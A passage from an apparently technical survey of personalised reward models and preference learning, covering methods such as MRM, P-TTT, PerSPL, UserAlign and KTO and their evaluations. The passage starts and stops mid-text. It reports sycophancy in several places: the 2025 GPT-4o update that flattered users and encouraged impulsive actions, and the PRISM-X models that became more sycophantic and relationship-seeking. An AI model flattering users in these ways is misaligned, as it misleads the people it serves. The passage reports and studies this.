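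Suppose the short note to Mara's friend scores 9 for brevity and 3 for warmth, and the longer letter scores 4 and 9. With a fixed profile that gives brevity 70% of the weight and warmth 30%, the short note wins by 7.2 to 5.5. If the model instead gives brevity 20% and warmth 80% because the message is a condolence, the longer letter wins by 8.0 to 4.2.

In an example from PRISM, one user's criteria changed with the topic. For music recommendations, specific and helpful suggestions had the highest weight. For a question about moral responsibility, helpfulness kept the same weight, but the model added a criterion for engaging with philosophical ideas.

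Zhang, Lin and colleagues first trained the model on worked examples of this reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for scoring the chosen response higher and for covering the user's explicit preferences, and added harder cases in a final stage. The 8-billion-parameter version reached 72.7% on Chatbot Arena, compared with 67.2% for a shared Bradley–Terry model of the same size. Versions that received one, two, three or four comparisons per user scored 59.8%, 64.6%, 72.7% and 72.5%, so a fourth comparison did not improve accuracy.

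The model needs no training for a new user, but it has to write out its reasoning before it can score anything. The Chatbot Arena test took about 14 minutes on eight GPUs. Averaging the scores from 16 attempts to infer the user's criteria with scores based on eight similar users raised accuracy to 75.9% and took 23 minutes.

### A starting point that adapts quickly

Cai and colleagues also use weights over shared features, but they learn the weights from which fitting starts. Their method, meta reward modelling (MRM), represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of two learned reward functions. All users start from the same weights w₀, and a new user's comparisons move the weights by one or a few steps. During training, the method takes such a step for each user and tests the adapted weights on that user's remaining comparisons. It then adjusts w₀ and the two functions to reduce the error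 after the step, with more emphasis on users whose errors stay high.

If the two functions happened to measure brevity and sourcing, Mara's chosen responses might lead by (0.6, 0), (0, 0.7) and (0.8, 0). Each comparison moves the weights by its lead, multiplied by the probability that the current model gives to the wrong answer. From w₀ = (0.5, 0.5), a step of size 1 gives

0.43 × (0.6, 0) + 0.41 × (0, 0.7) + 0.40 × (0.8, 0) ≈ (0.58, 0.29),

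so Mara's weights become about (1.08, 0.79). The output is an ordinary reward function, and the cost is a single update of two numbers.

With features from a newer pretrained reward model, MRM predicted 65.2% of unseen users' choices on PRISM, one percentage point more than the shared reward. Its lead was 0.7 points with features from the older model that most of the other methods used.

Cai and colleagues also report accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users, which was about 38% for MRM and lower for the other methods. They take this as evidence that some people's preferences are hard to learn. Chance could produce a similar figure, because each PRISM user has only a few test conversations. If the model were 65% accurate for every user and each user had ten test comparisons, the worst tenth would still average about 37%.

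### Why past choices in the prompt may not be enough

The simplest design puts the user's past comparisons in the prompt, labels each response as chosen or rejected, and trains the reward model to use them. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether such models use the labels. The researchers swapped "chosen" and "rejected" in some of a simulated user's past comparisons without changing the text. They kept only cases in which every user type that fitted the new labels would make the opposite choice on the test pair, so a model that used the labels correctly should have reversed its prediction. When their original predictions were right, the models reversed them only 14% of the time.

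The models did use the history. Adding it raised one small Qwen model's accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new test pairs was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions the user asked before. If Mara's labels were reversed, she would appear to like anecdotes and long letters, but a model that identified her only by her question about pasta would make the same prediction as before. Instructing the models to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. On one dataset, it lowered the share of predictions that reversed when the labels did from 21% to 8%.

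Their own method, P-TTT, writes the history into the model's parameters. It uses test-time training, which means updating part of a model while it is in use. For each past comparison, the method takes the network's internal activations at the end of the chosen and rejected responses, k⁺ and k⁻. It then changes a matrix W inside the network by

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ,

where η is the step size and v is a direction in the network that raises the reward. In a simplified model with one updated layer, this changes the score of a new response with activations k by an amount proportional to

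Σ (k⁺ − k⁻) · k,

where the sum runs over the past comparisons. A response gains if it resembles what the user chose more than what they rejected.

For the short note, the products with Mara's chosen responses might be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.7, and those with the rejected ones 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3. Adding the first three and subtracting the others gives 0.7. Swapping all the labels changes this to −0.7, so the labels must affect the calculation, whereas they may have no effect when they are just words in a prompt. In this simplified form, the method also computes a weight vector over shared features in one step. P-TTT reversed its prediction in 78% of cases in the swap test.

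The next table gives accuracy in per cent with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and four past comparisons per user. UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 contain two and four simulated users, each of whom judges responses by a single quality, such as honesty. PersonalLLM has 120 simulated test users, 20 of them unseen.

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 49.9 | 58.4 | 48.8 |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 53.3 | 60.5 | 51.1 |
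| PLUS | 51.8 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| VPL | 50.2 | 57.7 | 50.1 |
| MRM | 69.6 | 59.4 | 58.2 |
| P-TTT | 75.4 | 64.0 | 61.3 |

MRM was the strongest baseline on two of the three datasets, and on all three with a 1-billion-parameter model. Like P-TTT, MRM turns the labels directly into parameter changes, so its strong results support Wang and colleagues' diagnosis. P-TTT beat the best baseline by 2.3 to 5.9 points. It was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as putting the history in the prompt, because the model processes the past comparisons once and can then score new responses without them.

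The experiments don't support a claim as broad as the paper's title. Neither model had more than about a billion parameters, whereas Ryan and colleagues found that examples in the prompt did help a 70-billion-parameter judge. All the users were simulated, and their past comparisons came from a shared pool of 100 pairs, so the same pairs appeared repeatedly during training with different labels. Ordinary preference data lack this overlap, which would make the problem harder for P-TTT than it was in these experiments.

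### Histories without preference labels

Many people leave a record of what they wrote or read but never compare two responses. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) rank candidates using only such a record. For Mara, the input might be her old reviews instead of her three choices.

A language model writes 64 candidates with the user's profile in the prompt. A small network then takes the model's internal states for the prompt, the profile and each candidate, and scores the candidate. Ma and colleagues trained the network on texts that users had written, such as headlines, tweets and reviews. The target score was ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording two texts share in the same order. The network needs no labels or fitting for a new user, only one pass over the profile text.

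The network has about three million parameters, but on all nine datasets it chose better candidates than four general reward models, each with seven or eight billion. Those models recovered at most 23% of the possible gain from picking the best of 64 candidates. On Amazon reviews, the small network's choices scored 0.264, about the same as VPL's 0.263, although VPL had labelled comparisons from each user.

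However, replacing a user's profile with someone else's at the ranking stage changed the average score by at most 0.0008, both for this method and for the other trained methods in the comparison. Ma and colleagues explain that the profile had already influenced the candidates when the language model wrote them. The ranker apparently learned which candidates resemble text that users write, but very little about the individual user.

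The training target also limits what we can conclude from the scores. Overlap with a person's own writing is a sensible measure for a tool that drafts their tweets. It is less useful for predicting the answers they want from a chatbot, since someone who writes long, chatty reviews may still want recipes without anecdotes.

### When a profile misleads

A profile can describe a type of person instead of the individual. Ryan and colleagues checked their personas against the sentence or two that each PRISM participant had written about what they wanted from a language model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o-mini judged that the persona matched the right person's statement in 56% of cases and a randomly chosen person's statement in 46% to 47%. Much of what the personas contained was therefore vague enough to fit many other people.

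Information about groups was a poor substitute for a person's own choices. Giving the 70-billion-parameter judge demographic details left its accuracy on PRISM at 54%. When P-GenRM scored responses using only the histories of eight similar users, its accuracy on PRISM fell from 65.3% to 57.7%. Similar users' histories helped only when combined with the person's own, and adding too many cancelled the gain.

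A correct inference can also do harm if the model applies it too widely. Li and colleagues simulated three raters who always chose the shorter of two summaries. The trained policy produced empty summaries for these raters, although the training data contained none. Li and colleagues consider this the right result, since the labels imply that shorter is always better. But a person who likes short summaries still wants a summary, and Mara's three choices about recipes, tax and trains can't show the limits of her preference for brevity.

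Criteria that change with the prompt reduce this risk. With OpenAI's o3 as the judge, P-GenRM's prompting method was 63.9% accurate on PRISM, compared with 58.5% for SynthesizeMe's fixed personas. Its prompt template also has a place for the user's stated wishes, so adapting to the topic may not explain the whole gap. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes agents that ask about an ambiguous request before acting on it. The model would learn more by asking Mara whether she wants a brief note or a fuller letter than it would from her three earlier choices.

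Ryan and colleagues warn that personalisation could make models more sycophantic, because a reward model that accurately predicts a user's approval will also give high scores to false statements the user likes to hear.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used predicted preferences to help groups agree. Their system, the Habermas Machine, takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question, and the system looks for a statement that the group can endorse:

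1. A language model takes all the opinions and writes several candidate statements.
2. A reward model takes one participant's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates. It repeats this for everyone in the group.
3. A voting rule, the Schulze method, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
4. The participants read the winning statement and write critiques, which the system uses to produce a revised version.

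The Schulze method picks the statement that beats every other one head to head, if there is one. If the majorities form a cycle, it compares the strongest chains of majorities between the statements.

Suppose five people discuss lowering the voting age to 16. Statement A supports the change, B supports it for local elections only, and C opposes it. The model predicts that two people rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. B then beats both A and C head to head by three votes to two, although only one person ranks it first. If the model is wrong about one opponent's second choice, and that person's true ranking is C, A, B, the correct winner is A.

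The research involved 5,734 participants. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterward. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative UK sample gave similar results. These results measure the whole system, and participants also rated its statements as clearer and more informative, so good writing may partly explain the preference. To isolate the reward model's contribution, researchers could give the model another participant's opinion and check whether the predicted ranking changes, as Ma and colleagues did with user profiles.

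Other objections concern the process itself. The system does not check facts, so a statement containing a false claim can win if the group accepts the claim. Participants do not talk to one another directly, whereas Habermas's account of deliberation depends on people exchanging reasons. They can use their critiques to try to correct the winning statement, but they can't object when the reward model wrongly ranks a candidate low, because they never see that candidate.

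## Learning from very few labels

A developer can run short of labels in several ways. One is that each newly generated response gets few labels, but scoring responses by their features largely makes up for this.

Labels per person are also scarce. Aiyer and Shao (2026) point out in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that a chatbot arena's January 2024 dataset contains 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. Hired raters can supply more, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts labeling at 10 seconds to five minutes and $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. But few people would make hundreds of comparisons to get better answers from a chatbot.

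Finally, a label may carry little information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged pairs of responses after three days. They picked the same response in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it slightly better. These samples are too small to establish a difference, and changing to "about the same" counted as a reversal. The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their reward model only on clear preferences, which left 291 of 821 judgments.

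### Guessing labels for unjudged responses

A language model can write thousands of responses for less than it costs to have people judge them. PerSPL, which Xu and colleagues introduced in October 2026, uses such responses to train a personal reward model. The responses come from a shared pool, one at a time and without labels, and the method guesses how each user would judge them:

1. Train the reward model on the labelled comparisons with the loss L_label + 0.01 · L_centre. L_label is the Bradley–Terry loss, and L_centre is the average of [(r⁺ + r⁻)/2]², where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The second term pulls the mean score of each pair towards zero, because comparisons alone leave an arbitrary offset for each prompt.
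2. For each user u, fit a curve f_u that never falls as the score rises. Preferred responses count as 1 and rejected ones as 0, so f_u(r) estimates the chance that a response with score r is one the user preferred. The lowest score at which the curve reaches one half becomes the user's threshold, δ_u.
3. Score responses from the pool. If f_u is above a confidence level τ, label the response z = 1. If it is below 1 − τ, label it z = 0. Skip the rest. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
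4. Retrain the model from a new random start with the loss α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_guess + 0.01 · L_centre, where L_guess is the average of −[z log σ(r − δ_u) + (1 − z) log σ(δ_u − r)].
5. Refit the curves, replace all the pseudo-labels and repeat.

Suppose a user's three preferred responses score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, and the rejected ones −0.8, 0.3 and −0.3. From lowest score to highest, the labels are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The fitted curve can't fall as the score rises, so the fit replaces the third and fourth labels with their average, 0.5. With τ = 0.8, a new response that scores 0.7 gets a pseudo-label of 1, one that scores −0.5 gets 0, and one that scores 0.2 gets none.

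The example also shows that the confidence level means little with so few labels. The curve reaches 1 after three comparisons and is based on the same comparisons that trained the model. In Xu and colleagues' tests, varying τ from 0.5 to 0.9 changed accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, although τ = 0.5 almost removes the filter.

Centring matters much more. Xu and colleagues prove that the loss for comparing responses across prompts exceeds the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss by at most a quarter of the variance of the pairs' mean scores. The table shows percentage accuracy on held-out comparisons. HelpSteer2 has simulated users who weigh five qualities differently. The Reddit data contain real raters' choices between summaries, with 100 labels per seen user.

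| Training | HelpSteer2, seen | HelpSteer2, unseen | Reddit, seen | Reddit, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 70.9 | 71.1 | 69.5 | 69.7 |
| Labels and centring | 70.9 | 71.0 | 69.4 | 69.5 |
| Labels and pseudo-labels | 66.5 | 69.7 | 63.7 | 68.6 |
| All three | 71.6 | 71.2 | 70.7 | 70.1 |

In these two settings and two similar ones, pseudo-labels lowered accuracy for seen users by 2.9 to 6.5 points without centring but raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with centring. For unseen users, who have the fewest labels, the gain with centring was at most 0.6 points and was clearly above zero in only one of the four settings.

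LoRe is a useful comparison for PerSPL because both use the same frozen features and the same kind of reward head. On Chatbot Arena, with 25 labels per seen user and 12 per unseen user, PerSPL was 83.0% accurate for seen users and 81.0% for unseen users, compared with 81.3% and 78.4% for LoRe. The test had 38 users and 571 held-out comparisons, so PerSPL's overall lead of 2.2 points amounts to about a dozen comparisons. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the ablation on this dataset, so we don't know how much of the lead comes from pseudo-labels. On Reddit, PerSPL led LoRe by 5.4 points for seen users with 100 labels each, and by 4.2 points when trained on labels alone, so most of that lead does not come from pseudo-labels.

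Wrong pseudo-labels can reinforce themselves. Mara, the user who chose a bare recipe and a short complaint letter, might want a long letter of condolence. A model trained on her choices would probably label short condolence notes 1 and long ones 0. The next model would learn from many false examples of Mara preferring short notes, and label the pool with more confidence. PerSPL keeps the real labels in the loss, fits the curves only to them and starts each round with a new model. But these precautions can't correct a mistake that none of Mara's real labels contradicts.

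Replacing old guesses helps only if the model improves. In control tasks, *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) first gave poor behaviour a reward of zero and later relabelled it with the updated reward model. Performance was worse without the relabelling, probably because the initial errors persisted.

The benefit of pseudo-labels also depends on which language models wrote the unlabelled responses. In a test with 20% of the real labels flipped, pseudo-labels added 3.2 points when the unlabelled responses came from the same six models as the labelled ones, but only 0.7 points when they came from two other models.

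Pseudo-labels can save more labelling when the aim is one model for everybody. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained a small classifier on 500 labels and used it to label other comparisons in Anthropic HH. A policy trained with DPO on these pseudo-labels did about as well as one trained on between 1,000 and 2,500 real labels.

### Choosing which questions to ask

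Instead of guessing a user's answers, a developer can ask the questions that reveal most. UserAlign, by Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, does this for a single prompt. A language model first writes a pool of responses, and the method assumes that the user's reward is a weighted sum of their features. It then proceeds as follows:

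1. Fit the weights to the user's answers so far, and find the response that scores highest.
2. Search all the weights that are still possible for the challenger that could beat this favourite by the widest margin.
3. Ask the user to choose between the two, and discard every set of weights that contradicts the choice.
4. Stop when no remaining weights give any challenger a lead above a threshold ε.

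Suppose dishes vary from −1 to 1 in spiciness and in how plant-based they are. The favourite is a mild vegetable risotto at (−1, 1), and the pool also contains a spicy steak at (1, −1), a vegetable curry at (1, 1) and a mild roast chicken at (−1, −1). The steak is the first challenger because it differs most from the risotto. If the risotto beats all three, the user's weight on spiciness must be zero or negative, and the weight on being plant-based must be zero or positive. No other dish on these scales can then score higher, so three questions would be enough even with 1,000 dishes in the pool.

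With a small pool, UserAlign no longer reduces the number of questions. For 20 text responses and ε = 0, it used 19 to 21 questions on average with simulated users. A plain knockout, in which each winner is compared with the next response, needs 19. For 40 images, UserAlign used 49 questions, compared with 39 for a knockout.

Asking only a few questions can still improve on the model's default answer. On a set of 100 prompts, the response found after five questions beat the default 85% of the time, compared with 96% after 21 questions. With a pool of 1,000 dinner suggestions, where a knockout tournament would take 999 questions, 20 questions gave a win rate of 97%, while fitting the weights to 20 randomly chosen pairs gave 83%.

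These savings depend on assuming that every answer is correct. A version that allowed for errors usually reached the limit of 199 questions without stopping. But if a person answers each question correctly 90% of the time, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is only 35%, and a single mistake can rule out their true weights.

Pădurean and colleagues also recruited 960 people. Among those who followed their own tastes in food, the win rate after ten questions was 86%, compared with 77% for random pairs. For images, the win rate after 20 questions was 82%, compared with 79% for random pairs, a difference well within the margin of error. Sessions lasted about seven and a half minutes on average, including the final ratings. The dinner suggestions were about a sentence long, so people might have been quicker to read all 20 in the pool and pick one, but the researchers did not test this.

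UserAlign needs a pool of candidates written in advance for each prompt, so asking more questions won't help if the pool contains nothing the user likes. It also treats prompts separately, so if a user's choices reveal a dislike of spicy food today, it won't use that information when they ask about dinner tomorrow. PReF, which also chooses its questions, keeps a user's weights for later prompts.

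Choosing which questions to ask has not reliably beaten asking random ones in wider tests. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, report that their two algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods on real preference datasets. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared uncertainty-based and random selection for DPO under the same labelling budget and found random selection hard to beat. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), no method did better with chosen questions than with random ones when the labels came from a real crowd. The researchers suspect that the crowd's preferences were too varied for models designed for a single person.

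### Recording how strong a preference is

A rater who has read two responses can often show, with little extra effort, how much better one is. Kaufmann and colleagues developed ResponseRank to learn from such signals of preference strength. It sorts each group of similar comparisons from the strongest signal to the weakest. When the signal is the rater's response time, the comparison answered fastest comes first.

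The method then applies the Plackett–Luce model to the comparisons themselves. Let sᵢ be the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses in comparison i. An imaginary comparison with a gap of zero goes last, and the probability of the order is the product, for i = 1 to n, of

exp(sᵢ) / [exp(sᵢ) + … + exp(sₙ) + 1].

With one comparison in the group, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose a rater answered one question in two seconds and another in nine. If the model gives the quick choice a gap of 0.5 and the slow one a gap of 1.5, the order has a probability of 0.19. Swapping the two gaps raises it to 0.39. Bradley–Terry gives a probability of 0.51 in both cases because it doesn't use response times.

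Using simulated response times reduced the number of labels needed by 17% to 39%, but real response times did not help on MultiPref. This may be because raters also had to rate individual qualities and justify their choices, which made the times harder to interpret. Asking raters whether a preference was slight or clear raised the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

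Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was the best signal, and it raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points. But it measures preference strength imperfectly, because four people who split evenly may all have strong but opposing preferences, and the method will still push the reward gap towards zero. Imai and colleagues estimate from ordinary labels how much preference strength varies, which avoids collecting extra signals but doesn't show which choices reflected strong preferences.

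### Accepting single judgments

Many chatbots let users give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Nobody has to read a second response, so a company can collect these ratings in ordinary use. Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced a loss for such data in *KTO* (2024). With g as DPO's implicit reward, the loss for one response is

- λ₊ · [1 − σ(g − z₀)] after a thumbs-up
- λ₋ · [1 − σ(z₀ − g)] after a thumbs-down.

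The weights λ₊ and λ₋ can compensate when one kind of rating is much more common than the other. The reference point z₀ is β times an estimate of how far the policy has moved from the reference policy on average. Training therefore raises the probability of liked responses and lowers the probability of disliked ones, both relative to this average shift.

KTO also limits the influence of labels that strongly contradict the policy. If a liked response has an implicit reward 4 below z₀, the slope of the loss is about 0.02, less than a tenth of its maximum. A DPO comparison that is wrong by the same margin keeps 98% of its maximum slope. KTO's smaller slope helps if the label is a misclick, but if the label reflects an unusual taste, KTO will learn little from it.

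The reference point can't replace a second response to the same prompt. In a comparison, the difficulty of the prompt and the generosity of the rater affect both responses, so they largely cancel, which doesn't happen with single ratings. If users like 90% of answers about recipes and 40% of answers about tax, a mediocre recipe will usually get a thumbs-up and a good tax answer may not, so the ratings partly measure which questions are easy. People also choose when to rate, and those who do may differ from those who don't.

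Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or outperformed DPO for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. But they made most of their single labels by splitting existing comparisons, marking the preferred response good and the rejected one bad. This gives each prompt one good and one bad label, a balance that real thumbs-up data lack.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and user ratings may have contributed. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting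 sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't estimate how much each change contributed, so the episode doesn't prove that the ratings caused the problem. Comparisons might not have prevented it either, because someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may well choose the same answer over a franker one. OpenAI had also tested the update against the previous version on a small number of users, who seemed to like the update.

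### Several labels on one pair or one label on several

A fixed label budget can cover many pairs once or fewer pairs several times. For learning one shared reward, labeling new pairs is usually better. In a Bradley–Terry regression, a second label on a pair adds exactly as much information as a label on a new pair with the same feature difference. But most new pairs differ in other features, so they help estimate more of the weights. *Llama 2* (2023) used simple two-way comparisons mainly to cover a wider variety of prompts.

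The advantage of collecting only one label per example depends on careful raters. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved for ordinary classification that labelling many examples once is better than labelling fewer repeatedly when worker quality exceeds a threshold, and that repeated labels are worth paying for below it.

In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments, ResponseRank used agreement between labels to match Bradley–Terry's final RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer pairs, but this required four labels per pair. A developer would therefore need 280 labels on 70 pairs to replace 100 pairs that could have had one label each. This makes sense only if suitable pairs are scarce or the developer needs the extra labels anyway, for example to measure disagreement.

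If the aim is to find which option has the highest average reward in a divided population, some repetition by the same person is unavoidable. Aiyer and Shao work out how much. Let p be the chance that a person prefers A to B. Under Bradley–Terry, the person's reward gap is

ln[p/(1 − p)] = Σ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ]/k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

Since pᵏ is the chance that A wins k times in a row, k answers from one person are enough to estimate the kth term. A single answer gives only the first term, which is why one label per person can produce the wrong ranking. Of the researchers' methods, the one that needs the fewest answers asks most people once or twice and a few people more often, then gives the longer runs extra weight because they are rare. In simulations with five language models, it used an average of 1 to 2.24 answers per person and task, even when the smallest difference in average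 reward was 0.002. Most of the labeling budget can therefore still go to new people and new tasks.

The result assumes that rewards lie within a known, limited range. In the earlier example where 10% of people find a response deeply offensive, summing the terms gives the correct ranking only after about 50 answers from each person. Repeated answers must also be independent. An arena could meet this requirement by having the same two language models write new responses each time.

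## How well personalised reward models predict real people's choices

A personalised reward model may have to predict the choices of seen users, whose other labels are in its training data, or of unseen users. The prompts can also be seen or unseen, which makes four tests of very different difficulty.

| | Seen prompt | Unseen prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Seen user | Training data include the person's other choices, and other people's choices between these responses | Training data include the person's other choices, but nobody's choices between these responses |
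| Unseen user | A few labels from the newcomer, and other people's choices between these responses | A few labels from the newcomer, and nobody's choices between these responses |

Only the right-hand column resembles a chatbot's work. The left-hand column is much easier, as Choi and colleagues' simulation showed.

Holding out a random fifth of all comparisons mixes these conditions and may also leak held-out answers into the training data. In PRISM, participants rated up to four responses to their opening prompt, which give up to six comparisons. If the training data show that someone preferred A to B and B to C, their held-out choice between A and C can be inferred from those two. With a random 80/20 split, about 36% of the held-out comparisons can be inferred this way. After these ratings, the conversation continued with the highest-rated model, so the second-turn prompt contains the response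 that won the first turn. Keeping all of a conversation's comparisons in either the training set or the test set prevents both leaks.

The wording of a response can also reveal whether it was the preferred one. For *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) first paired text by real authors with rejected alternatives from a language model. Simple classifiers could detect the machine-written text without learning anything about preferences, so the researchers switched to alternatives written by people.

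### What the usual score leaves out

Most studies report within-prompt accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response gets the higher score. This measure suits choosing between two candidates for one prompt. Random guessing scores 50%, but even a perfect model would score below 100% because people are inconsistent. If someone picks their favourite 90% of the time, the model can predict only 90% of their choices.

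The measure gives a near tie the same weight as a strong preference, and it can't detect arbitrary offsets between prompts. It also covers only existing responses, so a model can rank them well and still be a poor guide to writing better ones.

Measured accuracy also depends on whether it is averaged over comparisons or over users. If a model is right on 80% of one user's 90 comparisons and 50% of another's 10, its accuracy is 77% over all comparisons but 65% when each user counts equally.

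### Simulated users and real users

Xu and colleagues compared PerSPL with seven other methods on four datasets. The table shows each method's within-prompt percentage accuracy for seen users. Simulated users made the choices in the first two columns, and real people made those in the other two.

| Method | PersonalLLM | HelpSteer2 | Reddit summaries | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, an existing reward model used unchanged | 81.6 | 67.0 | 64.5 | 80.3 |
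| Bradley–Terry, one reward for everybody | 88.8 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 80.3 |
| VPL, a vector inferred from comparisons | 89.6 | 59.6 | 57.0 | 64.9 |
| GPO, a small network that learns from a few example choices | 89.1 | 65.8 | 63.8 | 79.4 |
| PAL, a mixture of prototypes | 84.7 | 57.1 | 56.9 | 58.4 |
| LoRe, weights over shared features | 94.6 | 69.6 | 65.3 | 81.3 |
| MRM, weights that adapt in a few steps | 91.6 | 70.7 | 70.0 | 80.7 |
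| PerSPL, with pseudo-labels | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.7 | 83.0 |

On PersonalLLM, LoRe is 5.8 points more accurate than the shared Bradley–Terry reward. On Chatbot Arena, it leads by 1.0 point for seen users and 0.3 for unseen ones, and both leads are smaller than the variation in its accuracy between runs, which is about two points. PersonalLLM suits LoRe unusually well because its simulated users have the kind of reward LoRe assumes and always answer consistently.

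The Reddit results look better for personalisation, with MRM 6.8 points ahead of the shared reward. But the shared reward did worse than the unchanged Skywork model on both Reddit and HelpSteer2, although it started from that model's features. Its training or settings were probably poor, and a weak baseline makes every method compared with it look better. On Reddit, MRM leads the Skywork model by 5.5 points and LoRe leads it by 0.8. Some of that lead may still come from a better shared reward rather than from personalisation, as it did when Eldagla and colleagues separated the two.

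VPL and PAL did far worse than the others on Chatbot Arena, but the comparison isn't a fair test of their designs:

- VPL ran on GPT-2 and PAL on OPT-350M, two small, old language models, as their released code prescribes. The other methods used 4,096 features from the much stronger Skywork model.
- The VPL and PAL code averages over all comparisons. The other scores on this dataset average over users.
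- VPL excludes long texts, so it was tested on 555 of the 571 comparisons.

PAL's result is 58.4%, with a standard deviation of 3.0, for both seen and unseen users, so its code may not have separated the two groups.

Rezk and colleagues tested the methods on unseen PRISM users, using the same base model for each, the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. PAL reached 62.5% accuracy and VPL 60.3%, while two versions of LoRe reached 56.5% and 60.3%. The methods' ranking on Chatbot Arena therefore probably reflects their base models more than how they personalise.

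The best shared reward reached 64.5% accuracy in this test, and no personalised method beat it. PReF came closest, at 62.7%. A second shared reward, which averaged scores over every word fragment instead of using only the last one, reached 59.2%, and four personalised methods beat it. The choice of shared reward therefore changed accuracy by 5.3 points, more than personalisation did. The paper's main text reports a wider gap, with 77.9% for the shared reward and at most 74.3% for the personalised ones, but those figures come from a single comparison by each of 139 users.

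### Asking the same people two years later

The most direct evidence comes from people judging models trained on their own feedback. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the original PRISM participants, from 52 countries. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with no further training
- the same model after ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM labels
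- the same model after personalised DPO, using the P-RLHF method, with a learned vector for each participant
- a Llama model with 8 or 70 billion parameters, whose prompt described the participant's demographics, in some cases with a summary of their preferences.

Participants first compared one response from each model to the same prompt. They chose the personally trained model in 31.8% of trials, the model trained on everyone's labels in 28.5%, the unmodified model in 22.0% and the prompted model in 17.7%. In trials where they chose one of the first two, they chose the personally trained model 53% of the time. The difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.054).

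After longer conversations, participants rated the models from 0 to 100. They rated the personally trained model 5.8 points higher than the untouched model and the pooled model 4.3 points higher, so about three quarters of the gain required no personalisation. The 1.5-point difference between the two trained models was statistically significant, but the difference in how often participants ranked each one first was not. The study had no condition in which people unknowingly used a model with somebody else's vector, so the 1.5-point gain may partly come from differences between the two training methods.

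Kirk and colleagues suggest that the gain may be small because people tend to raise the same topics as before. A model trained on pooled data can learn which answers suit each topic, and so adapt to the people who raise it without using their IDs. Changing tastes are unlikely to explain the small gain. When participants reread what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% said it still reflected their preferences.

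Some of the benefit of training came from style. Both trained models wrote longer first responses than the original model, by about 50 characters on average, and each extra 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being chosen by 1.57. The personally trained model still had an advantage over the original after adjustment for length. Training also made responses more sycophantic and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and participants rated responses with these traits more highly. A reward model could therefore predict choices accurately by favouring traits that may serve people badly over time.

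The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's profile. Across all trials, the simulated rankings matched the human ones closely, with a correlation of at least 0.98 between the models' overall scores. But there were only four models to place, and the simulation says much less about individuals:

| Who ranked the four models | Matched the participant's favourite |
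|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% |
| The participant's own ratings, turned into a ranking | 68.8% |

When GPT-4o read the participants' conversations, it also reversed the personally trained model's narrow lead over the pooled one, the most important comparison for personalisation. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model in its input best 45% of the time and the last one 7%, compared with 24% and 29% for people. Simulated users were also more sycophantic than real ones and avoided subjects such as abortion and immigration, so they didn't test the models on the same conversations.

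This is a reason to be cautious about favourable results from simulated judges, including those in Li and colleagues' own evaluation of P-RLHF.

### Does better prediction produce better responses?

Rezk and colleagues also tested whether accurate reward models lead to better text. They built a dataset, Pref-LaMP, from the abstracts and titles of researchers' papers. For each abstract, the preferred response is the author's own title, and the rejected one is the title of a paper on a similar subject. This let them compare generated titles with the one the author wrote.

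They used the reward during generation. At each step, the language model proposes several possible next tokens, and the method picks the one with the highest value of

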